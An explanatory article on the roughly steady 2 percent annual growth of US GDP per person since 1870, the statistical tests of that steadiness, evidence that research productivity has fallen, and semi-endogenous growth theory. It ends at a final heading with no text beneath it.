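# Two percent a year: the steady growth of US GDP per person since 1870

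## How steady US growth per person has been since 1870

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. To compare living standards over time, economists correct GDP for inflation and divide it by the population. In the United States, this measure of GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since 1870. The long-run rate changed less than one might expect through electrification, two world wars, the Great Depression and the spread of computers. Over much of the same period, the country multiplied its research effort. Growth economists have spent decades trying to explain this combination of fairly steady growth and rising research effort, and people who disagree about whether artificial intelligence will speed up growth now cite it too.

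A quantity that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts US GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars, a nearly 17-fold rise. His figures from 1929 onward come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the national accounts, and the earlier ones are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. No agency compiled GDP in the nineteenth century, so historians have had to reconstruct it. Williamson (2026), in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928*, lists the works behind one such reconstruction, including a study of the service sector from 1839 to 1899 and another of federal receipts from 1861 to 1875.

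Jones plots the series on a ratio scale, a logarithmic axis on which every doubling takes up the same height, whether from $2,000 to $4,000 or from $32,000 to $64,000. Growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line on such an axis, and the US series stays close to one. The only deep drop came in the Depression. Output per person fell by 29 percent between 1929 and 1933, according to the BEA table reproduced in September 2025 in DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars*. It was above its 1929 level again by 1939.

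### Why theorists care about a straight line

In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts", broad regularities that a theory of growth should account for. One was that output grows "at a steady trend rate", both in total and per worker, as Ben-David and Papell (1994) recall in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*. Under most assumptions about saving, investment and invention, growth either fades as returns diminish or reinforces itself and accelerates, and only particular assumptions keep it constant. A century of roughly constant growth is therefore evidence against many theories, even before considering more detailed data.

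Theorists responded by building models with a balanced growth path, along which every quantity grows at its own constant percentage rate. Jones says that Solow, Lucas, Romer, and Aghion and Howitt designed their growth models with the steady US record in mind. Growth can continue indefinitely on such a path, but Jones does not predict that it will, and warns that other facts and theories give reasons to doubt it.

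Growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow and others developed in the 1950s, divides growth among its sources. Jones writes output per hour as a product of three terms:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × (H/L) × Z

Y is output, L is hours worked, K is the stock of physical capital, and H is labour adjusted for education and other skills. The number α, between zero and one, is the weight of capital in production. Z is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Statisticians calculate TFP as a remainder because they cannot observe it directly, so it includes better management and measurement errors as well as better technology. Capital enters as a ratio to output because better technology leads firms to build more capital, and this form of the equation credits that extra capital to TFP.

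Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Total factor productivity (TFP), the residual in this accounting, contributed 2.0 points, the changing make-up of the workforce 0.3 and the ratio of capital to output only 0.1. TFP's contribution fell from 3.2 points a year in 1948–1973 to 0.8 in 1973–1990, then rose to 2.3 in 1995–2000. Jones attributes the entire slowdown after 1973 to TFP, and adds that economists have not convincingly identified what caused the slowdown.

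### The averages, period by period

The table gives Jones's averages for GDP per person, together with the rise that each rate would produce if it lasted a hundred years.

| Period | Growth per year | Rise over a century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% | 5.7-fold |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% | 9.1-fold |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% | 11.8-fold |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% | 6.1-fold |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% | 12.4-fold |
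| 2001–2007 | 1.72% | 5.5-fold |
| 1870–2007 | 2.03% | 7.5-fold |

The growth rates in the first two rows differ by less than half a percentage point, which is hard to see on a ratio scale. Yet if two countries started level and grew at those rates, the faster one would be almost 60 percent richer after a century. It is fair to call the rates "roughly constant", but the difference between them would matter a great deal to the people living in the two countries.

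The measured growth rate also depends on which years are compared. Growth appears to have risen if the record is divided at 1929, but Jones finds almost no change when dividing the twentieth century at 1950, with growth of 2.06 percent a year before and 2.16 percent after. Jones chose 1929 and 2007 because both were business-cycle peaks. Other starting years can give very different rates. In the BEA's table, output per person grew by 2.8 percent a year from the bottom of the Depression in 1933 to 2007, but by only 1.8 percent a year from the wartime high of 1944 to 2007.

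### Growth since 2007

Growth has been slow since 2007. Gross national product (GNP) per person, in 2017 dollars, rose from $55,910 in 2007 to $68,689 in 2024, or 1.2 percent a year. These figures come from the table that DBnomics reproduces, which gives inflation-adjusted output as GNP, the amount a country's residents earn at home and abroad. GNP is close to GDP. In 1929, GNP per person was $864 in 1929 dollars, compared with GDP per person of $858 in the BEA's *Gross domestic product per capita*.

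Growth has been faster in recent quarters. GDP per person was 1.9 percent higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 1.8 percent higher in the third, according to the BEA's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, updated on 29 October 2026. Adding the second-quarter figure to the older table gives average growth of about 1.3 percent a year between the second quarters of 2007 and 2026. That average is approximate because it combines GNP and GDP data, but no plausible correction would raise it to 2 percent.

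This slowdown is easy to miss if you look at total GDP instead of GDP per person. Total GDP grew by 2.0 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, based on the BEA's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)*, but the population also grew, so GDP per person rose more slowly.

The financial crisis explains part of the low number, since 2007 was a peak. Starting from the low point of 2009 raises the average through 2024 to 1.65 percent a year, while starting from 2007 and stopping in 2019, before the pandemic, lowers it to 1.1 percent. If output per person had grown at Jones's long-run rate of 2.03 percent after 2007, it would have reached about $78,700 in 2024. The actual figure was 13 percent lower. On a ratio-scale chart that starts in 1870, that gap is less than a twentieth of the height of the whole rise, which is one reason not to judge steadiness by eye. Including the years through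 2024 barely changes the average since 1870, which comes to about 1.9 percent.

The latest figures will also change. In its second estimate, the BEA (2026) put growth of the whole economy in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.5 percent. The figure became 2.2 percent in the yearly revision of the accounts on 30 September, as the release history in the BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) shows. The agency had lowered its figure for the last quarter of 2025 from 1.4 percent at first to 0.5 percent two estimates later. Corrections to one quarter barely affect a long average, but corrections to whole decades have a larger effect, and they matter for the best-known test of the 2 percent record.

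### What the statistical tests can detect

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of annual GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is too high by only about 5 percent of GDP. In Jones's data, growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987.

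Formal tests on the yearly growth rates also found no sign of a lasting change in average growth. A time trend fitted to the rates rises by 0.013 percentage points per decade, which is indistinguishable from zero. When growth is above or below its average in one year, only about a quarter of the deviation carries over into the next, so growth soon returns to its average. Jones also searched for the single date at which a shift in average growth fits best. That date was 1933, but the test statistic was 2.14, far below the 6.17 needed as evidence of a shift. Jones then compared average growth in 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, leaving out the Depression and the war. The two averages differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

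That last comparison is much weaker than it looks. Jones reports a 95 percent confidence interval for it of −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. Growth varies widely from year to year. In the BEA's present figures, for example, output per person fell by 2.7 percent in 1982 and rose by 6.2 percent in 1984. With only a few decades of data on each side, the test could not distinguish an unchanged growth rate from one that had doubled. The interval reflects uncertainty about the underlying growth rate, and so about how far the trend can be extrapolated. The averages Jones calculated are simple arithmetic and don't have this uncertainty.

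Ben-David and Papell came to a different answer with similar data, Maddison's estimates for 16 countries up to 1989. They knew that earlier authors had reached opposite conclusions about the United States by averaging over different spans. Paul Romer, using 40-year averages, saw growth rise between 1840 and 1978, while Moses Abramovitz, using moving averages, saw it slow between 1870 and 1953. Ben-David and Papell therefore let the data choose the date of a break. Their regression, in simplified form, is

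Δy = μ + θ·DU + β·t + γ·DT + α·y₋₁ + lagged changes + error

where y is the logarithm of GDP per person and y₋₁ its value a year earlier. DU switches on after the break and allows a one-time jump or drop in the level. DT lets the slope of the trend change. The test asks first whether α is below zero, which would mean that output tends to return to a trend line after a shock instead of staying wherever the shock left it. If so, long-run growth is −β/α before the break and −(β+γ)/α after it.

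For the United States, the estimated break year is 1929. The estimates β = 0.0090, γ = 0.0023 and α = −0.54 imply long-run growth of 1.67 percent a year before the break and 2.09 percent after. The change in slope is statistically significant.

The two results are compatible, since Jones found no sign of a large lasting change in growth and Ben-David and Papell found a modest one. Their rise of 0.42 points lies well inside Jones's interval, so his comparison could not have ruled it out. A comparison of average growth rates treats each year as a separate noisy draw, while the trend-break regression uses the level of output. Slumps in the American record have tended to end in recoveries, which keeps output near its trend line and lets the regression estimate the slope of that line more precisely than the scatter of single years would suggest.

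Even the modest change is partly recovery from the Depression. Ben-David and Papell extended the pre-1929 trend and found that the United States had returned to it by 1940. Growth after that averaged 1.90 percent a year, compared with 1.69 percent on the old trend. They describe the American case as close to a simple return to the earlier path. Their model allows only one break in trend per country, so it cannot capture both a rise after 1929 and a separate slowdown after 1973.

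Both papers used Maddison's older estimates for the years after 1929 as well as before. The BEA's current figures show output per person growing by 2.3 percent a year between 1929 and 1987, compared with Jones's 1.75 percent. Over 58 years, that difference compounds to about 40 percent. If the trend line through 1880–1929 is unchanged, the imaginary economist's forecast for 1987 is roughly a quarter too low, rather than 5 percent too high. Jones's later survey, which uses the BEA's figures after 1929, shows growth slightly slower before 1929 than after, the reverse of the 1995 paper. Much of the 1929 forecast's apparent accuracy was therefore due to the older data. It now looks more likely that annual growth rose by about half a percentage point after 1929 than that it stayed the same, though slow growth since 2007 has undone some of that rise.

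### Where the pattern does not hold

Growth did not follow a straight line before the nineteenth century. Drawing on Maddison, Jones puts GDP per person for Western Europe and the United States together, in 1990 dollars, at $590 in the year 1, $780 in 1500, $1,240 in 1820, $3,350 in 1900 and $26,200 in 2006. It grew 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. An economist in 1820 who extended the trend of the previous three centuries to 2006, as in the 1929 exercise, would have predicted about $1,640, when the true figure was 16 times as high.

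Population growth sped up as well. In estimates by the economist Michael Kremer that Jones cites, world population grew by 0.00035 percent a year between one million and 10,000 BCE, so slowly that it took almost all of that time to increase 32-fold. One family of models explains the long acceleration with a feedback loop. Land is fixed, so in a poor economy better technology mostly feeds more people instead of making each of them richer. More people then have more ideas, which improve technology further. If the gain from ideas outweighs the shortage of land, growth speeds up over the centuries. Whatever the right explanation, steady 2 percent growth dates only from the last century and a half, and it followed a very long period in which the growth rate was rising.

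Other rich countries do not share the American pattern. Jones found that Japan's average growth rate was 4 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1900–1929, and that it declined by almost 0.2 points a year after 1950. Growth in Austria, Germany and Italy also jumped and then declined, though less steeply. Jones suggests that this was due to reconstruction, because new investment earned unusually high returns where war had destroyed factories and equipment, and growth slowed again as the capital stock recovered.

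Ben-David and Papell doubt that recovery fully explains the faster growth. In 13 of their 16 countries, output per person returned to its old path after the break and then kept growing faster than before. Japan's long-run rate rose from 1.92 to 5.98 percent in their estimates. They suggest, following the economist Mancur Olson, that a great upheaval breaks up the interest groups that had blocked a better use of resources. But their method allows only one break and their data stop in 1989, so a fast post-war boom that later faded would appear as a permanently higher rate. The declines that Jones measured after 1950 suggest that the boom did fade. Either way, a single trend line fits the United States and Canada much better than it fits Japan or most of Western Europe. Economists study the American trend because they use the United States to represent the technological frontier, where growth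 has to come from new ideas rather than from catching up.

All of these figures depend on price indexes. To measure real output, statisticians must decide how much of a change in price reflects inflation and how much reflects a better product. That is difficult when a good improves quickly, and harder still when nothing like it existed before. For example, the accounts record an antibiotic at its price, no matter how much a patient in 1870 would have paid for it. Missed quality gains would make true growth higher than 2 percent. They would make growth less steady only if the share missed changed over time, which it may well have, since the economy has moved from grain and steel towards medicine and software. Jones points out that the accounts more or less assume no productivity growth in government services, so they leave out any improvement there.

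## Research effort has multiplied while growth has not risen

Around 1990 several economists built models in which growth comes from research that firms pay for in the hope of profit. The best known are by Paul Romer, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. The models differ in detail, but Jones showed that all of them rest on much the same idea production function, an equation that gives the flow of new ideas from the research effort and the stock of existing ideas. In its simplest form it is

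growth rate of A = δ × R

A is the stock of knowledge, which determines productivity, R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. Growth depends on the number of researchers, not just their share of the workforce, because any number of people can use the same idea. In Jones's example, once Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak had designed the Apple computer, a factory could copy the blueprint at almost no cost.

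The equation implies what economists call a scale effect. If the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate permanently doubles too. A subsidy that moves workers into research raises growth permanently, and two countries that pool their research grow faster than either did alone. The models assumed a labour force of constant size, which hid an awkward consequence. If the labour force grows by a steady percentage each year and the same share of it does research, the growth rate of income per person should rise exponentially.

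Jones tested this prediction by counting scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D). The United States had fewer than 200,000 in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan had about 120,000 in 1965 and more than 400,000 in 1987. Over the same decades, TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. When Jones regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers, he found a zero or negative long-run effect.

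Noise in annual growth rates weakens Jones's comparison of growth before and after the Depression, but it matters much less here. Under the models, a fivefold rise in researchers should have raised growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, and even an imprecise estimate shows that it did not. The number of researchers rose steeply in all four countries Jones examined, so their combined number did too, and the problem remains even if ideas cross borders and a single country is the wrong unit to study. The models could be right only if something else had reduced growth exponentially, at a rate that offset the rise in researchers, and Jones could find no plausible candidate.

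### Growth per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, turned this argument into a measurement. They start from an identity:

growth rate of productivity = research productivity × research effort

The identity always holds because research productivity is defined as growth divided by effort. But the assumption that research productivity stays constant, as δ does in the models above, can be false.

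They measure research effort as R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, using the average income of men with at least four years of college as that wage. If such a worker earns $100,000, a billion dollars of spending counts as 10,000 researchers, even if some of it went on equipment. Dividing by a price index instead would bias the test, because research budgets grow along with the economy, so growth per inflation-adjusted dollar would fall even if Romer's equation were exactly right.

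For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending in the national accounts' category of investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014, or 4.3 percent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, so the calculation restates Jones's earlier finding with better data over a longer period.

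*Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, by the same economists in MIT Sloan Management Review, puts the decline in research productivity at 5.3 percent a year and concludes that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth per person constant. That rate is an average over some 70 years. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s, and it rose slightly in the 1990s. At the pace of those later decades, it would take more than 25 years to halve.

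### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Research productivity can fall across the whole economy even if no single product has become harder to improve. In the late 1990s Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young, and Peter Howitt each pointed out that a larger economy also makes more kinds of product. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product has the same number of researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Most growth models of the following years therefore kept the assumption that research productivity is constant for each product. To test that assumption, Bloom and colleagues had to look at single products.

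Bloom and colleagues' leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The number grew by close to 35 percent a year for nearly half a century. To measure research effort, they added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wage of skilled workers. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate of transistor counts would have risen to more than 600 percent a year.

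The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose R&D counts. A narrow measure, which counts each firm's R&D in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, gives a factor of 8, and a broad one gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that figure means little, because Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The most worrying possible error is missing research by early firms that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise in effort. To avoid this, Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild Camera and Instrument. Help from other fields, such as a discovery in materials science, would have the opposite effect, making chip research look more productive than it was.

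For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the researchers compare yields with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. For medicine, they compare falls in deaths from cancer and heart disease with research on those diseases. They also study publicly traded companies, measuring output by growth in sales, market value, employment and revenue per worker, according to a Stanford University summary, *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017). Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of these firms.

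| Area | Measure of output | Fall in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | TFP | 5.1% | 14 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | 10 |
| Four crops | Yields | about 5% | 14 |
| Cancer and heart disease | Reduced mortality | about 5% | 14 |
| Publicly traded firms | Four measures of firm growth | about 10% | 7 |

The firm data are the weakest of these. A company's sales or market value can stall for many reasons unrelated to its research, and firms often slow down as they mature. The case studies have better data but may not be typical, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge. They also miss progress that comes from replacing one product line with another, as when electric power replaced steam. The figures for the whole economy include such progress, and they fell as well. Together, the results make it unlikely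 that effort per product has stayed constant.

Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number yields less than double the ideas. This would account for part of the fall in research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which effective research effort grows at only half the measured rate. Research productivity for the whole economy would then have fallen about ninefold since the 1930s instead of 41-fold.

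### Why percentage growth is the yardstick

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted the arithmetic but asked of the specification, "why should that be the benchmark?" The calculation compares the number of researchers with the percentage growth of productivity, and a constant percentage is a growing amount. Two percent of the $3,000 that the average American produced in 1870 was $60, while 2 percent of $50,000 is $1,000. A different measure can reverse the result. Chip research has become far more productive if it is measured by the number of transistors added per researcher, which rose more than 100,000-fold from 1971 to 2014 as doubling every two years multiplied the transistors on a chip about three million times.

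Bloom and colleagues measured growth in percentages because the theories they were testing do. Those theories hold that a constant number of researchers can sustain percentage growth, and therefore imply that a research subsidy raises growth forever. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a given percentage. They call this "a convenient definition" and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. DeLong's question is therefore a good reason to distrust the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", at least as a description of what happens in laboratories. It does not affect the rejection of the scale effect, and percentages are the relevant measure for judging whether 2 percent growth can continue.

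### Patents as a direct count of ideas

More recent work tries to separate the discovery of ideas from the growth that follows. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and notes that they do not move together, so the choice of measure matters a great deal.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents to count ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, and studied the link from R&D to patents separately from the link from patents to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose, as did the response of patents to extra R&D. In the late 1970s, a 1 percent increase in a firm's R&D went with 0.26 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it went with 0.48 percent more. These are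 correlations within firms and don't prove that the extra R&D caused the extra patents.

The result matters partly because falling patents per researcher helped motivate the theory that ideas get harder to find. Fort and colleagues also find that decline when they look only at publicly traded firms, as Bloom and colleagues did for their firm-level results. But those firms' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, fell from 73 to 12 percent. When Fort and colleagues count breakthroughs, or citations from other firms, output per research dollar rises even among publicly traded firms. They adjust R&D spending for consumer prices instead of wages, which they consider cautious because it counts better-paid, more skilled researchers as additional input.

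Their second link, from patents to growth, did not weaken either. Firms whose patent stock grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and the relationship was strongest in the later years. The growth left over after accounting for patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure among the things that could hold growth back. They also raise the possibility that firms now gain less from other firms' ideas, in which case ideas would still be part of the problem.

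These findings are consistent with the fall in growth per researcher. Fort and colleagues find the same divergence in their own data, where R&D tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, but they dispute the explanation. Even on the explanation, the two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues relate a firm's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to increase its stock by 10 percent, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. Each researcher can therefore contribute less to percentage growth even if patents per researcher rise and a 10 percent larger stock is worth as much as before.

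Patents are also an imperfect count of inventions, because firms keep some secret. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become scarcer. Still, their findings make it harder to assume that finding ideas is the whole problem. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, adding researchers would raise growth less than the identity implies. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this point about treating AI as an army of researchers.

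### Whether the average researcher has changed

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) accept that research productivity has fallen and look for the cause in the ability of researchers. The share of American workers doing research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already in the field, the newcomers would have lowered average ability. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that it fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

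Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. In a survey of college graduates that followed some of the same people over time, those who left research earned less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. The survey begins in the 1990s, so for earlier decades they extrapolate from census data, and the estimate depends more on their model.

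Bloom and colleagues expected their measure of effort to allow for this, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to R&D spending. But they noted that if college expansion lowers the ability of graduates in general, the graduate wage rises too slowly, and dividing R&D spending by it overstates research effort. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of the wage, so this flaw alone is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

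There is some direct evidence of falling ability. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test, and find that scores fell among those who became scientists and engineers but not among other workers. They also find that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received roughly 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that inexperience could explain part of the gap. So could the growing amount newcomers have to learn, which the economist Benjamin Jones has proposed as a reason inventors now start later and work in larger teams.

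A later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data to 2021, again finds that researchers' average ability halved, and concludes that the fall in research productivity is half as large after adjusting for ability. That would leave a fourfold fall to explain out of the eightfold fall that Bloom and colleagues measured between the 1960s and the 2000s. This decline in ability would stop once the share of workers in research stopped rising, whereas a real exhaustion of ideas would continue. In their 2024 version, Ekerdt and Wu calculate that treating the part of the productivity decline due to ability as temporary makes the long-run growth rate in a standard model 1.85 times as high, a gain of half a percentage point a year.

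## How growing research effort can produce constant growth

If each researcher adds less and less to the growth rate, a country can grow at a steady pace only by adding researchers. In the 1990s Jones, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom built this into the models of Romer and others. Economists call the result semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, growth comes from research but lasts only while research effort keeps growing.

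### The idea production function

The theory rests on one equation for the flow of new ideas:

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year. Nobody can count ideas in comparable units, so economists use TFP to measure A. S is research effort, and the three Greek letters are constants.

θ (theta) sets how productive research is overall. λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many.

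φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that past discoveries help, as calculus helped physicists. A negative φ means that they leave less to find, perhaps because researchers made the easiest discoveries first. If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate depends only on the number of researchers, as in the models of around 1990 whose scale effect Jones rejected. Semi-endogenous theory requires only that φ be below 1.

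*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) finds that a φ of about −2 fits the figures for the whole US economy if λ is 1. With that φ, each time TFP doubles, a researcher adds a quarter as much to it per year as before, or an eighth as much in percentage terms. For computer chips, φ is about 0.8, and for corn and soybeans, around −5 or −6.

### From research effort to income

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of TFP:

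g_A = θ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

This growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_S, and the bottom grows at (1 − φ) times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = λ × g_S / (1 − φ)

The constant θ has dropped out, so making research more efficient raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate.

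Income grows faster than TFP because better technology makes it worthwhile to build more capital. Suppose output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. Rearranging gives output per worker:

Y/L = A^(1/(1−α)) × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so K/Y is constant and output per worker grows at g_A / (1 − α). GDP per person grows at the same rate if the share of people in work doesn't change. The Z in the earlier growth accounting corresponds to A^(1/(1−α)).

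With λ = 1, φ = −2 and α = 1/3, if research effort grows by 4 percent a year, TFP grows by 4/3, or 1.33 percent, and income per person by 1.33 ÷ (2/3), or 2 percent. These rates are close to the American experience since the 1930s, when research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year. If effort grows by only 1 percent a year, TFP grows by 0.33 percent and income per person by 0.5 percent.

An economy that starts at some other growth rate moves towards these rates. If TFP grew by 3 percent a year while effort grew by 4 percent, the bottom of the fraction would grow by 9 percent and the top by 4, so TFP growth would slow until it reached 1.33 percent. The approach need not be smooth in every version of the theory. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) study a model in which knowledge also becomes obsolete. If existing knowledge hinders new discoveries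 strongly enough, the model economy alternates between periods of high and low innovation. They chose the values that produce these cycles to stress-test the theory and did not fit them to any actual economy.

### Why a larger share of researchers does not raise growth permanently

Research effort is roughly the population multiplied by the share of people doing research. Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year and the share is constant, so income per person grows by 0.5 percent a year, as in the example above. The country then doubles the share once and keeps it there. The growth rate doubles at first, to about 1 percent, because twice as many people are looking for ideas. But TFP now rises faster, which makes further percentage gains harder, while research effort has gone back to growing by 1 percent a year. Growth therefore drifts back to 0.5 percent. Income ends up about 41 percent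 higher than it would otherwise have been and stays that much higher, which economists call a level effect. If φ were 1, the same decision would permanently double the growth rate.

A level effect can change growth for a long time. In this example, half of the extra growth remains after 40 years. Jones calculates that if TFP growth starts at 2 percent and its long-run rate is 1 percent, it takes 14 years to fall to 1.5 percent when φ is −2, and about 200 years when φ is 0.8, as in the chip industry. Someone watching for a few decades could easily mistake a level effect for a permanent change in growth.

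The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent, so in the long run research effort cannot grow faster than the population. The theory therefore implies that long-run growth in income per person is proportional to population growth. The relevant population is that of all the countries producing new ideas, because a country like Luxembourg also grows through the work of researchers elsewhere.

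Better researchers can sustain growth in place of additional ones only if their ability rises by a constant percentage forever. In a model by the economist Robert Lucas it can, because people learn in proportion to what they already know. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. It would mean that a child whose parents have twice the skills of another child's parents learns twice as much in each hour of school. If each year of education instead raises a person's productivity by a fixed percentage, giving everyone twenty years of schooling produces a large one-time gain.

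One could object that the theory makes a similar assumption about population, which must also grow by a constant percentage. Jones replies that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, whereas nothing comparable governs the growth of ideas. This is a good reason to model population growth as proportional to population, but it does not guarantee that the growth rate will be positive.

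### Why the theory does not predict a straight line

Semi-endogenous theory explains how growth could stay constant while research effort multiplied, but not why it did or why the rate was 2 percent. Both depend on how fast research effort grew, which the model takes from the data. If population growth alone had driven research effort, American GDP per person would have grown at a rate far below 2 percent a year.

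*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) distinguishes a balanced growth path from a constant growth path. Growth rates are steady on both, but only a balanced path can last forever. If a country raises the share of its income going into factories by the same percentage every year, its growth rate could be steady for decades, and higher than its long-run rate, until the share could rise no further. The US record might look the same on either path.

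Growth stays constant only if the several forces behind it add up to a steady total, which would be a remarkable coincidence if each moved erratically. Jones thinks it more plausible that each rose fairly smoothly, as years of schooling did between 1950 and 1993. An essay on the blog Nintil gives another reason the total could be steady, which is that many technologies improve quickly and then slowly at different times, so their sum is smoother than any one of them. The essay also shows that uneven growth can look constant on a ratio scale. It takes a constant-growth curve, adds noise and several temporary bumps, and raises the growth rate by a tenth in 1950, and an exponential curve still fits the result.

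### Where the 2 percent came from

Jones has used the theory to divide American growth among its sources. The 2002 paper covers output per hour from 1950 to 1993. The 2022 paper gives a rougher division of growth in GDP per person since the 1950s, and *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) repeats it. The figures are percentage points of growth per year.

| Source of growth | Output per hour, 1950–1993 | GDP per person since the 1950s |
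|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Better allocation of talent | not separated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | not applicable | 0.2 |
| Population growth | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Capital and other | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The education figure is the easiest to check. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. If each year raises output per worker by 7 percent, the four extra years raise it by 28 percent, or a little over 0.6 percent a year.

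The 2002 paper measures research effort by the number of scientists and engineers in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, on the assumption that Americans benefit from ideas found in any of these countries. That number grew by 4.8 percent a year, while total employment in the five countries grew by 1.2 percent. Most of the growth in research effort therefore came from a rising share of workers doing research, and the other quarter came from a growing workforce.

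The figure for talent reflects the fall of barriers that had kept people out of work they would have done well. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. Jones tentatively puts the figure at 0.3 points, based on one study of this change, but notes that another study found that manufacturing resources became less well allocated over time.

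The split between research share and population in the later accounting also depends partly on assumptions. Jones attributes to new ideas the 1 percentage point of growth that remains after subtracting everything else. He assumes that a 1 percent rise in research effort raises income by a third of a percent and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. Population growth then accounts for 0.33 points, and the growing research share for the other 0.67. The example with φ = −2 implies that income rises by half a percent instead of a third, which would raise the contribution of population to 0.5 points. In the 2002 paper, a range of plausible values puts that contribution between 0.06 and 0.40 points. Under all of these assumptions, population growth explains at most a quarter of the 2 percent growth.

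Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide past TFP growth differently, between machines and workers. They attribute most of it to machines, whose productivity in a given task rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. This is compatible with the earlier accounting, because people had to find the ideas that improved the machines.

### Why Jones expects slower growth

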